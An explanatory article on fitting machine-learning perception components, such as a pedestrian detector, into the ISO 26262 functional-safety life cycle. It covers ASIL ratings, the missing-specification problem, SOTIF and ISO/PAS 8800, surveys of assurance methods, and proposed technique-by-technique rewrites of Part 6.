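# Building confidence in machine learning for safety-critical cars, and fitting the methods into the ISO 26262 life cycle

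## What ISO 26262 asks for and why a trained network does not fit

Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. For cars, its main reference is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in November 2011 and revised in December 2018. The standard covers a system from first concept through production and service to scrapping. Carmakers and their suppliers use it to show that they have reduced the risk from malfunctions to an acceptable level. The industry has nearly 20 years of experience developing and applying it, according to HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a set of slides from an automotive engineering firm.

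ISO 26262 was developed for software that people specify, write and inspect. Many cars now also contain machine learning (ML) components, software whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data instead of from written rules. These are usually neural networks that turn camera, radar or laser readings into a description of the car's surroundings, a task called perception.

In a car with a forward-facing camera, a neural network might mark any pedestrians in each image, and a short piece of ordinary code might then work out whether one of them is in the car's path and, if so, apply the brakes. This system can hurt people either by failing to brake for a pedestrian in the car's path or by braking hard when nobody is there and a lorry is close behind.

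### From hazard to safety goal

ISO 26262 begins with the concept phase. Engineers define the "item", here the braking function with its camera, processor and link to the brakes, then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list the situations the car may meet, consider what the item could do wrong in each, and rate the result. No design exists yet, so they reason about functions rather than parts. *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis* (Sini and Violante, 2020) describes such an analysis of an emergency braking system, done with a driving simulator. The failure was modelled crudely, by switching the system off without warning the driver. Sini and Violante used a simulator because the analysis normally relies on brainstorming among experienced engineers, which makes it hard to repeat and not very objective.

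The rating has three parts. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or injuries the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and grades how likely the car is to be in the situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and grades how easily the people involved, including those outside the car, can avoid the harm. A lookup table turns the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. A rating of QM (quality management) is below A and means that ordinary good practice is enough.

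For classes of 1 and above, the table reduces to a sum of the three class numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Suppose analysts rate a missed pedestrian in town as S3, because the impact may kill, and E4, because cars do much of their driving in town. If an attentive driver can normally brake in time, controllability is C2, the sum is 9 and the hazard gets ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the hazard gets ASIL D, even though the camera, network and street are the same.

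A study by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, shows the same effect in a full analysis of automated lane centring. It rated the hazard of steering too little and leaving the lane as ASIL B for systems that keep the driver engaged, and as ASIL D for every system in which the driver might not be watching. The study found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability for highly automated cars, some of which may have no steering wheel, so it used C3 to be cautious. The more a carmaker relies on its perception network, then, the higher the ASIL for the network's task tends to be.

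Each hazard keeps the highest ASIL it received in any situation and leads to a safety goal, a top-level requirement that inherits that ASIL. The braking example needs two safety goals. Sini and Violante worked with the goal that the system brakes when there is an obstacle ahead. The opposite goal is to prevent unintended activation of the emergency brake. It is the example in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, an early critique of the standard by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch. The two goals conflict because a more sensitive detector misses fewer people but brakes for more shadows. Spanfelner and colleagues argue that better technology may shift this trade-off but will not eliminate it.

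### The V-model and the tables of Part 6

Engineers next refine the safety goals, one level at a time. "Brake for pedestrians in the car's path" might become a functional requirement to detect a pedestrian at 40 metres and request braking within a fixed time. From that, engineers derive technical requirements on the camera, the processor and the software, and then a software requirement that the detector report every pedestrian in the image. These steps form the left arm of the V-model, a development scheme in which each level of specification has a matching level of testing. The right arm covers tests of single software units, of the units together and of the finished software, followed by validation of the safety goals in the vehicle. At every step, someone checks the new work against the specification one level up. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence,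 that the system is acceptably safe.

Part 6 of the standard covers software. Much of it consists of tables that list techniques and grade each one by ASIL. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce one from the first edition, on how a software architecture should handle errors. One of its rows reads:

| Entry | Technique | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
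| 1c | Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |

Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means no recommendation for or against. The letter in "1c" marks the technique as one of several alternatives. For alternatives, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018) requires developers to apply a suitable combination of techniques, from the table or elsewhere, and give a rationale for their choice. If the pedestrian function carries ASIL D, the standard highly recommends two independent detectors running side by side. At ASIL B, it makes no recommendation for or against them.

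A developer may therefore replace a technique recommended in the tables with an unlisted one, given an argument that the replacement meets the underlying requirement. HORIBA MIRA complains that "tick box" mentalities are still noticeable in the industry, although the standard mostly specifies what to achieve and often leaves open how. This flexibility could allow ML components to meet the standard, but someone still has to supply the argument. Many of the table entries concern source code (variable naming, code inspection, the share of code that tests exercise), and only some of the 75 techniques that Salay and colleagues counted apply to a network.

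### How a network gets its behaviour

To build the pedestrian detector, engineers collect many road images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. The network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. There can be up to hundreds of millions of them (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019, *Safely Entering the Deep*). The weights start out random, so the network's first boxes are random too. A training program compares those boxes with the human-drawn ones, computes an error score, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. Engineers use a separate set of images to choose among settings, and a third set, kept out of training altogether, for the final test.

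The test estimates how often the detector misses pedestrians, even though nobody has written down what a pedestrian looks like. If the held-out images contain 10,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 50, the estimated miss rate is 0.5 percent. The true rate is probably between about 0.4 and 0.7 percent, provided that the test pedestrians are an independent, fair sample of those the car will meet.

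Salay and colleagues name four traits of machine-learned components that make them difficult to assess. The most familiar is opacity. In a Bayesian network for weather forecasting, each node can represent a named quantity, such as temperature. The weights of a pedestrian detector have no such labels, so an assessor sees only numbers. Borg and colleagues conclude that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing, both standard methods in ISO 26262, do not apply.

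A trained detector also has a measured miss rate above zero, and Part 6 has no provision for using this number. Programmed software has bugs too, but the standard does not require developers to measure how often it fails. According to Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, the standard assumes that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It applies failure probabilities to hardware, for which manufacturers have long records. The detector's miss rate is only an estimate, and one car on one stretch of road can do better or worse than the average.

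The detector also depends on incomplete data. Its training images are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of what cameras record on real roads, and they include few dangerous cases, such as a child running out between parked vans, because these are rare in life. The detector can learn coincidental patterns in the sample, such as most pedestrians being on zebra crossings. Roads and clothing also change after data collection ends, so the sample may become less representative over time.

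Neural network training is unstable. It searches for good weights step by step and can settle on many different sets of them. Two runs on the same images may produce detectors with similar scores but quite different internal workings, and changing the images can change the result again. An engineer who fixes one function in ordinary code can usually keep the assessment of the others, but after a network is retrained, an assessor cannot assume that any part of an earlier analysis still holds.

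### A specification nobody can write

These traits matter more because the assessor has no full description of correct behaviour to check the detector against. Spanfelner and colleagues explained in 2012 why none exists, and their argument recurs in later work on ISO 26262 and machine learning.

A specification can be treated as a mapping from inputs to outputs, f: I → O, which is complete if it gives an output for every input the system may receive. An anti-lock brake can receive infinitely many combinations of wheel speed and brake pressure, but the physics of a sliding tyre covers them all, so engineers can derive a complete specification from it before they build anything. They can then check each step down the V-model, because the level above defines the correct output in every case.

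To make the goal of preventing unintended braking testable, engineers have to replace "unintended" with a technical condition, as in "do not brake if there is no obstacle". They then have to define "obstacle", which requires defining "pedestrian". For the detector, I is the set of all possible camera images. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions. No formula sorts them into images with and without a person. Engineers have examples, which specify the correct output only for the images they include.

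This breaks the chain of checks between the safety goals, which concern pedestrians, and the general-purpose network and training algorithm, which would work equally well on pictures of fruit. Engineers can verify that the algorithm runs as designed and that every artificial neuron computes what it should, as code coverage rules would require. Spanfelner and colleagues accept that such tests are necessary but find them of little use as evidence that the safety goals are met. Good performance on the training images also adds little evidence, because training makes the network agree with those images as far as it can.

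The critique also covers systems without neural networks. One of its main examples is an airbag whose designers had defined an accident as a certain acceleration in a certain direction. When a pothole produced the same acceleration, the software followed its specification and fired the airbag, and the car crashed. Engineers can examine the airbag's rule at the design stage and think of potholes, but the pedestrian detector's rule is created only by training, after the main design decisions, and even then nobody can read it.

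Salay and colleagues adopt a narrower form of this argument. They note that people seem to understand categories such as "pedestrian" partly through examples, so training on examples may be the only way to build the function, and a standard that insisted on complete specifications would rule it out. But engineers can still specify a good deal. They can write "identify pedestrians" as a requirement and trace it properly to a hazard. They can specify the data, such as how many night scenes and wheelchair users it should include, and check the collection against that list. They can also state partial rules. For example, if a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, the software can discard taller detections.

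This reduces the problem but does not remove it. A height rule catches some false alarms but does not help when the network misses a person, and a list of data requirements covers only what its writers thought of. The pedestrian detector's safety requirement is to find pedestrians, and this is the part of its behavior that nobody can define. Specifying only the safety requirements, rather than everything the software does, might satisfy ISO 26262 and would help with a thermostat or a wiper motor, but it does not solve the problem for the detector. By Salay and Czarnecki's weighted score, a missing specification makes about half of the standard's verification and testing methods unusable, even for a component that people can read.

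### Malfunctions and functional insufficiencies

It is also unclear whether a missed pedestrian falls under ISO 26262 at all. The standard covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and expressly excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition to cover shortfalls in nominal performance, but ISO put them in a separate document, ISO 21448, published as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022.

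ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or SOTIF, covers harm from functional insufficiencies, which are performance limits or specification gaps that can cause harm without any fault. If a cracked solder joint cuts off the camera, or a programming error swaps left and right, the braking system has malfunctioned and ISO 26262 applies. If the camera, processor and code all work as designed but the network misses a man in a dark coat against low sun, the system has a performance insufficiency. The low sun is a "triggering condition", a circumstance in which an existing weakness leads to dangerous behaviour. It is an insufficiency of specification if nobody thought to require the detection of people lying in the road. A rough test is to imagine replacing the system with a new, flawless copy, which would fix the cracked joint but still miss the man in the coat.

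In its introduction to the standard, ISO (2022) lists failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and lack of robustness to varying sensor input among the causes it addresses, and says they matter particularly where machine learning is used. It concedes that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because the remedies differ. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and guards against departures from it, whereas here the safety of the intended function is itself in doubt. The two can still be hard to tell apart in a trained network. Salay and colleagues count a defective training set as a fault, yet its effect on the road, such as the network not recognising a pedestrian, looks just like an insufficiency.

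SOTIF also works differently from ISO 26262. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. Engineers look for triggering conditions, change or restrict the function where it fails, and use long test drives and simulation to find hazardous scenarios they had not thought of. They compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion, such as an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics. A network's miss rate is useful in this comparison. But Salay and Czarnecki, writing while the first version was in preparation, noted that SOTIF worked at the level of hazard analysis and vehicle testing and had no counterpart to the software requirements of Part 6. The team training the network therefore still had no table to work from. ISO did not address machine learning specifically until December 2024, when it published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road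 vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. ISO also lists both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for revision, and HORIBA MIRA gives late 2027 as the likely date for a third edition of ISO 26262.

### Three properties that researchers measure instead

With no complete specification to check against, researchers have mostly looked for evidence in three properties of the network itself.

Robustness is how far a model's output stays correct when something disturbs its input, such as rain on the lens, sensor noise or a pattern designed to fool it. It addresses the concern that training data is incomplete, because if a detector handles disturbed images, there is more reason to expect it to handle images missing from its training set.

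An uncertainty estimate is a number or set that a model gives with its output to indicate how far to trust that output. It addresses the residual error rate, because a car that is warned when the detector is likely to be wrong can slow down or fall back on a simpler system.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its output. It addresses opacity and might also make up for some of the missing specification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that every reviewer already knows what a pedestrian is, so they could spot bad logic in an interpretable pedestrian detector without a written definition.

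Instability has no such remedy among the three, and after each retraining engineers have to measure all of them again.

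## What the surveys collected and the gap they reported

By 2020 researchers had published many methods for measuring or improving these properties. In *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning*, Serna, Diemert and colleagues (2020) surveyed the literature from the perspective of an engineer who has to meet the standard. They placed the methods on the V-model and discussed how each could help in the major phases of development. They reported that researchers had developed individual techniques but that engineers had "minimal guidance" on supporting a standard such as ISO 26262. A team building the pedestrian detector could find one paper on generating foggy test images and another on estimating uncertainty, but little guidance on whether a function at ASIL C needs either technique.

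Several other surveys reached similar conclusions. Their research questions and methods of selecting papers differed, which limits how far their counts can be compared.

### How the surveys chose their papers

Borg and colleagues asked how engineers verify and validate safety-critical machine learning in any industry. They started from 14 papers and followed citations backwards and forwards until they had 64. Most of the papers appeared either between 2002 and 2007, when researchers wrote mainly about neural networks in flight controllers, or between 2013 and 2016, when they wrote mainly about cars. Borg and colleagues concluded that carmakers could learn from the aerospace work, but they found "no agreement" on how best to develop safety-critical deep neural networks (those with many layers).

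They also held six workshops with partners in the Swedish automotive industry and, in the summer of 2017, collected questionnaires from 49 practitioners, 20 of whom worked mainly on cars. Twenty-nine of the 49 said their organisations found the verification and validation of machine learning particularly challenging, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared for it. Robustness worried the respondents most. The solutions proposed in the 64 papers, however, dealt most often with opacity, and half of the 16 practitioners who commented on this said they had not expected it. The respondents thought simulated test cases were the most promising approach and probabilistic methods, which include uncertainty estimates, the least promising. Borg and colleagues recruited them through their own network and LinkedIn, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the ratings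 are better evidence of what worried safety engineers than of which methods work.

Rabe, Milz and Mäder surveyed only automated driving in *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain* (2021). They took the first 40 results from each of four databases, removed duplicates and unsuitable papers, and added eight from reference lists, for a total of 52. They excluded methods that apply only to cars whose driver must keep watching the road, so their survey leaves out work on ordinary emergency braking. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) covers aircraft as well as cars and includes 217 papers from 2015 to 2020. It groups them under robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, direct certification and safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error within safety limits.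 Its larger total probably reflects its wider scope more than any disagreement about how much research existed.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) follows a model through four stages (data management, learning, verification and deployment) rather than counting papers. For each stage, it states what a safety engineer would want and lists the methods that help. Its tables contain about 60 methods and 35 open challenges, with some challenges at every stage.

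Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, set out to test a suspicion. They believed that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems faster than they were checking whether it was safe there. They went through six years of papers from 16 conferences and journals and found 140 relevant ones. To their surprise, 38 concerned the use of machine learning in the design of such systems and 36 the safety of systems that contain it, which is hardly a gap. (Another 74 used machine learning as a tool for safety analysis, and a few papers fell into more than one group.)

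They then wondered whether their search had missed papers that put machine learning into cars without mentioning safety, so they searched two large conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport for machine learning terms alone. One had no papers in six years on the safety of systems with ML components, and the other had only a couple. This supports their suspicion for the automotive field, though researchers may prefer to submit such papers to safety conferences. The main search found 15 such papers in safety journals and conferences, some of them about automated driving.

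Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, describe a "vast and fragmented literature", divided by industry, type of AI and phase of development. They found no generally accepted, structured approach to development. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, reviewed standards and regulation as well as research. They counted 102 relevant standards in preparation and judged that the automotive ones paid less attention to data and the whole life cycle than general AI standards did. The rules also differ between the European Union, the United States and China, which makes it harder to build one product for all three. Ullrich and colleagues chose their references mainly from experience, with a targeted search to supplement them, so their survey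 is an informed judgement that another team could not reproduce step by step.

These surveys share some authors and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent surveys. Borg and one of his co-authors also helped write the survey by Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, and several of the surveys build on the same early analyses of ISO 26262 by Salay and Czarnecki. However, the counts by Rabe and colleagues and by Askarpour and colleagues are based on separate searches, and both point to neglected areas.

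### Where the methods fall on the V-model

The words "verification" and "validation" cause confusion when machine learning engineers and safety engineers read the same plan. In safety engineering, verification checks a product against its specification, and validation checks whether the finished system does what its users need, which for ISO 26262 includes meeting the safety goals in the vehicle. Ashmore and colleagues warn that in machine learning, "validation" usually means the repeated checks developers make during training to choose settings. The table below uses the safety engineers' meaning and combines the methods listed by Ashmore and colleagues with those listed by Rabe and colleagues. The last column gives the paper counts from Rabe and colleagues.

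| Phase | Families of methods | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Data specification | Describing the operational design domain; hazard analysis adapted to ML; checks for gaps and labelling errors; generated images | Few: 9 papers on the domain, 9 on data |
| Training | Choosing the network design; training on disturbed images; combining several networks; building in uncertainty estimates or interpretability | Many: 15 papers |
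| Verification | Tests on held-out images; coverage measures; deliberate fault injection; mathematical proofs about small input changes | Many: 17 papers, a figure that includes validation |
| Validation | Simulated driving; generated fog and rain; tracing a network's errors to their effect on the car; road trials | Few that relate results to real driving conditions |
| Operation | Monitors on inputs and outputs; fallback systems; recording for accident investigation; managing updates | Moderate for monitoring and system design: 10 papers. Few for updating |

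Rabe and colleagues counted a paper under every phase to which it contributed, so the figures add up to more than 52. They also recorded how each proposal had been evaluated. Of the 32 papers on training, verification and validation, 23 had a quantitative evaluation. Only one of the nine papers on specifying the operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the function should work) had one, and four had no evaluation at all. Part of this difference is probably because researchers can score a new training method on a public set of road images, whereas a better way of writing down a domain has no obvious score. The figures therefore reflect how easy the methods are to measure as well as how mature they are.

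The shortage at the top of the table matters most, because the domain description and the choice of data have to take the place of a complete specification, which nobody can write. Yet Borg and colleagues found that none of the solutions in their 64 papers addressed requirements specification or the engineering of a network and ordinary components into one system. Rabe and colleagues add that researchers who extended a data set often did so while working on something else, and did not test the extension's separate effect.

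For the pedestrian detector, the first difficulty is knowing whether the images cover the domain. Ashmore and colleagues separate inputs that the environment can produce, such as a fly on the lens, from those that a failure elsewhere in the car can produce, such as a cracked lens. Engineers can list the failures by going through the car's design, though they may have to generate many of the images artificially. They have no such list for the environment, and Ashmore and colleagues call measuring completeness an open challenge. Labels raise a similar but smaller problem. One person drawing boxes may label someone walking astride a bicycle as a pedestrian while another labels them as a cyclist, and the network learns from both.

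Validation has a different weakness, which is that many tests and proofs concern image changes that are easy to define mathematically, such as a small shift in every pixel, while safety engineers need to know about conditions such as rain. Some methods do add realistic fog or lens distortion to road images, but Ashmore and colleagues found that most verification methods did little to connect their results with the conditions a system will meet. Only five of the papers that Rabe and colleagues reviewed tried their methods in real-world implementations, and the other implementations ran in simulation.

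During operation, engineers can run a simple, trusted monitor beside a less trusted component, a long-standing practice in safety-critical systems. They have no similar precedent for updating. Ashmore and colleagues list 12 deployment methods in their tables, only two of which support updating. They attribute this to how few manufacturers had large fleets of autonomous systems in use at the time. Ullrich and colleagues later proposed that manufacturers retrain networks offline and have them checked again at regular intervals, much as Germany requires periodic inspections of cars. They argue against letting each car keep learning on its own, because its safety would then depend on where and how its owner had driven it.

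### What a team cannot look up

The tables in Part 6 of ISO 26262 grade techniques by ASIL, but the lists of ML methods do not. Ashmore and colleagues show which activities and desirable properties each method supports, and Rabe and colleagues sort methods by phase and by the maturity of their evaluation. If two competent teams had to justify a pedestrian detector at ASIL D, one could focus on mathematical proofs and the other on a large simulation campaign, and an assessor would have no agreed reason to prefer either or to demand both.

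Engineers were unsure where a network belonged in the standard. Participants in Borg and colleagues' workshops asked whether to treat it as a single software unit or as a larger component. They also asked whether a wrong classification could count as a hardware failure and, if so, whether the standard's numerical targets for hardware would apply.

A numerical target would not be enough by itself. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues give a dangerous failure rate of about one in a billion hours for the strictest levels in general industrial and aviation standards, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous operation. In machine learning, people often regard 99 percent accuracy as excellent. A detector that is wrong on one image in a hundred and handles ten images a second makes 360 errors an hour. Most of these may be harmless, because the next image corrects them or the missed person is on the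 far pavement. Others may last for several seconds, since an image the detector gets wrong usually resembles the next one. To convert errors per image into dangerous failures per hour, the team must know how errors cluster and which ones affect the braking decision, and no standard formula provides this information.

Other measures lack pass marks too. Code coverage reveals little about what a network has learned, so researchers have proposed other coverage measures, such as the share of artificial neurons that a set of test images activates. Ashmore and colleagues accept that more coverage has theoretical value, but they found no demonstration of its practical benefit and concluded that it was "impossible to define coverage thresholds". A team can report that its tests activated 90 percent of the neurons, but nobody can tell the team whether a car with 95 percent would be safer. It is also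 unclear whether one threshold could suit every application.

Even if every result were good, the team would still have to combine them. Suppose a detector misses 0.5 percent of pedestrians and a monitor flags 90 percent of unfamiliar images. Multiplying the two miss rates would leave 0.05 percent of pedestrians unnoticed, but this is valid only if the monitor also flags 90 percent of the images with missed pedestrians. The monitor's score doesn't establish that, because it was measured on a different set of images and covers only unfamiliar ones, while many images with missed pedestrians may look familiar.

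Redundancy raises the same difficulty. ISO 26262 recommends independent redundancy at ASIL D, so the team might add a second detector that also misses 0.5 percent of pedestrians. Both detectors would miss the same pedestrian once in 40,000 cases if they fail independently, but once in 200 if they always fail together, in which case the second detector adds nothing. Two networks trained on the same images will probably miss some of the same pedestrians, and Ashmore and colleagues list the degree of independence between such networks as an open question. The team therefore cannot easily show that it has followed the recommendation.

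The loss of evidence after retraining also affects suppliers. Developers often take a general-purpose network that someone else has trained and train it further on their own task. Ullrich and colleagues point out that proofs about the original network then no longer apply. If each carmaker is going to retrain the network, a supplier cannot validate it once and sell it to ten of them as a safe part, as it might with a conventional component.

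### Which complaints still held in late 2026

ISO/PAS 8800 resolved the complaint that no automotive standard dealt specifically with AI safety. It was still a draft when Ullrich and colleagues published their survey in November 2024. The published version gives engineers a shared life cycle, which Serna and colleagues did not have in 2020, so a team in 2026 had a much better idea of where a neural network belongs. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating the charge left in a car's battery, describes how the two standards fit together. Engineers break down the safety requirements as ISO 26262 requires, then allocate some of them to the AI system, to which ISO/PAS 8800 applies.

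ISO/PAS 8800 gives teams less help with choosing methods. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes it as a framework or guidance for building convincing safety claims, and a framework of this kind does not specify which tests to run at ASIL D or what result is good enough. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), published after ISO/PAS 8800, still calls it "a major hurdle" to show that an AI system complies with ISO 26262 at the higher levels. That paper presents its own monitoring framework as a solution, which is some reason to stress the difficulty, but its description matches the earlier surveys.

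Pavlitska and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compared standards by whether they cover five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to new inputs, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. In their assessment, ISO 26262 covers none of the five, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers some, including generalisation. A standard counts as covering a weakness if it deals with the topic, so a team may still have to find its own measure and pass mark. Guidance on language models in vehicles is even less settled, and *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) calls the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 "currently incomplete".

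The findings about neglected phases are harder to bring up to date. Rabe and colleagues counted papers only up to 2020, and Ashmore and colleagues made their remark about updating in 2019, so neither can show how far researchers have since filled the gaps in data specification and updating. On data, Ullrich and colleagues found in 2024 that automotive standards covered data mostly in connection with test scenarios, and that neither the automotive nor the general AI standards had yet systematically combined data-based checks with functional safety.

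The lack of rules on methods, pass marks and how to combine results was the part of the gap that had changed least. ISO opened a project on methods and metrics in June 2026, a year and a half after it published the framework.

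## Adapting ISO 26262 technique by technique

The most conservative way to close the gap is to keep ISO 26262 and rewrite only the requirements that do not fit a trained network. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), engineers at the safety consultancy exida, argue for this in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*. They say a new standard for machine learning would take a great deal of work to draft, review and negotiate, and might contradict existing standards. Carmakers already expect their suppliers to follow ISO 26262.

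A network also always works with other components that ISO 26262 already covers. The pedestrian detector, for example, receives images from ordinary software, runs on a processor and passes its bounding boxes to ordinary braking code. Using a single process for all of these parts, engineers could trace a failure through the whole braking function. The standard is also flexible enough to help, since it lists methods such as fault injection tests without defining them in detail, so a team could work out an equivalent for networks without breaking any rule.

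In *Developments in ISO 26262*, Ward (2024), who heads functional safety at HORIBA MIRA, calls the standard's principles well established and widely accepted. Some companies have already adapted other familiar procedures in the same way. Torc's *Introducing The ML FMEA* adapts failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part can fail and what would follow. USCAR, a research body of the US carmakers, modelled its DL-SPICE guidelines for deep learning on Automotive SPICE, which sets out good practice for developing car software.

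### Which techniques survive

How realistic this is depends on how much of the standard would need rewriting. In a 2017 analysis, Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo reviewed the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the 2011 edition. Of the 75, 34 concern software units, the smallest pieces that developers build and test separately, and 41 concern the architecture that connects them. Salay and colleagues assumed that networks would appear only inside units and that programmers would still write the architecture. For the same reason, they advised ISO not to encourage end-to-end networks. Their assumption left the 34 unit-level techniques to assess, which they sorted into three classes.

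Some techniques apply to a neural network unchanged. Most of these are black-box tests, in which the tester looks only at inputs and outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the component contains code or weights. In error guessing, for example, an experienced tester picks inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, such as a person half hidden by an umbrella. Fault injection also works, although it changes the component's internals. Engineers can break links between artificial neurons or change weights at random, then observe the effect.

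Other techniques, such as the walk-through, need adapting. In a walk-through, a developer takes colleagues through the code step by step so that they can spot mistakes. Colleagues can't follow a neural network's reasoning by reading a list of its weights, so the team first needs a way to make that reasoning visible.

The remaining techniques, about 40 percent of the 34 (roughly 14), have no counterpart in a network. One example is the rule against using the same variable name for more than one purpose. Most of them are probably rules for source code. Part 6 lists ten design principles for units, including limits on pointers, recursion and jumps, and Salay and Czarnecki later judged that these fit machine learning poorly. Radlak and colleagues cite the 2017 analysis as finding 70 percent of the highly recommended techniques usable, but the analysis itself reports that about 40 percent do not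 apply, whatever the degree of recommendation, which leaves about 60 percent.

Many of the techniques that apply unchanged are highly recommended, but mostly at the lower ASILs. The share of the standard that carries over is therefore below average at ASIL C or D, where a pedestrian detector is likely to be.

For the techniques that do not carry over, Salay and colleagues propose that ISO write requirements in terms of intent. For example, the rule on variable names is meant to prevent confusion that could hide a bug, so ISO could instead require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques. A programmer would comply by naming variables carefully, and a machine learning engineer might comply by choosing a more readable type of model. The change would also help developers who use functional or logic programming, because the current tables are written for languages such as C and Java.

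The word "accepted" is hard to apply to machine learning. Programmers have had decades to agree on what makes code clear, but Salay and Czarnecki found in 2018 that most good practice in machine learning had not yet reached consensus or been written down. When a requirement is stated by intent, an assessor has little to enforce until the profession agrees on what satisfies it.

### Rewriting Part 6

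The 2018 report applied this idea to Part 6. For each requirement, Salay and Czarnecki restated the text, judged how far it applied to a network trained on labelled examples, and proposed new wording where it did not. The report counts 83 methods, up from 75 in the earlier count, which seems to have left out the eight coding guideline topics.

They first estimated how much damage two obstacles do, the missing specification and the network's opacity. For each ASIL *a*, they computed a score:

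S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here R is 2 if the standard highly recommends method *m* at that ASIL and 1 if it recommends it, and C is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if not. The score is therefore the usable share of the methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. If engineers have a specification but cannot read the component, the average score is 0.26 for verification methods, because most reviewing is no longer possible, and 0.97 for testing methods.

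A missing specification cuts both scores to about half. The report gives no score for a component with both problems, such as the pedestrian detector. But a method that either problem rules out is still ruled out when both are present, so the detector can score at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. New wording has to make up for these losses.

Requirement 6.4.1 is an example of the rewriting. In the original, the software safety requirements must cover every software function whose failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement, so that engineers can check the software against them and trace the reasoning back to the hazard. But nobody can completely specify "pedestrian", so the new version, 6.4.1ML, keeps the original sentence and divides the safety requirements into the strongest partial specification of behaviour that engineers can write and a specification of the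 data.

A partial specification is valuable because it covers every possible image, including those in no data set. It can contain necessary conditions, such as a maximum height for pedestrians, and sufficient conditions, such as that a standing object with a properly connected head, torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian. It can also contain invariants, which are changes to an image that should leave the answer the same. If F is the detector, I is an image and g is a function that adds snow, then F(g(I)) should equal F(I). Engineers can use this invariant to generate snowy training images from dry ones, and then to test the trained network.

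These rules have a limit that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. Software cannot apply the rule about arms and legs until it can recognise an arm, and "arm" is as hard to define as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing bodies with jointed wire-frame models instead of words, though engineers still have to train such models partly from examples.

The data specification must compensate for what the rules miss. It must ensure that the images cover the possible inputs and that dangerous situations appear more often than they do on the road, so that the network makes fewer errors in them. A child stepping out between parked vans might be one scene in a million in traffic but one in a thousand in the training set. Under a companion requirement, 6.4.8ML, engineers must check that coverage is "adequate", but the requirement gives no figure.

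The rewriting of requirement 9.4.5 is less convincing. The original requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, and to add tests or justify the shortfall if coverage is too low. It lists three measures: the share of statements the tests run, the share of branches they take, and a stricter one that checks whether each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The purpose is to find gaps in the tests and unintended behaviour, such as a branch that no requirement called for.

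A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever an image shows, so a single test image can run almost every line of code and give nearly full statement coverage. The new version therefore allows measures designed for networks, such as the share of neurons that the tests activate. It also requires any added test images to meet the data specification, which discourages teams from raising their score with images that no car would encounter.

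Neuron coverage keeps the form of the original code coverage requirement but serves only part of its purpose. A programmer can read a line of code that the tests missed and find out what it does, but when tests leave a neuron inactive, engineers usually cannot tell what it would have done.

The report treats other requirements more briefly:

| Requirement in Part 6 | How it applies to a network, according to Salay and Czarnecki |
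|---|---|
| Coding guidelines and design principles (5.4.7, 8.4.4) | Mostly not at all, though the aim of making the component understandable still matters |
| Detecting and handling errors (7.4.14, 7.4.15) | Well; two networks of different types, trained on different data, can serve as redundancy |
| Verifying a unit (8.4.5) | In general, but reviews depend on progress in interpretability |
| Testing a unit (9.4.3) | In general, with some methods adapted |
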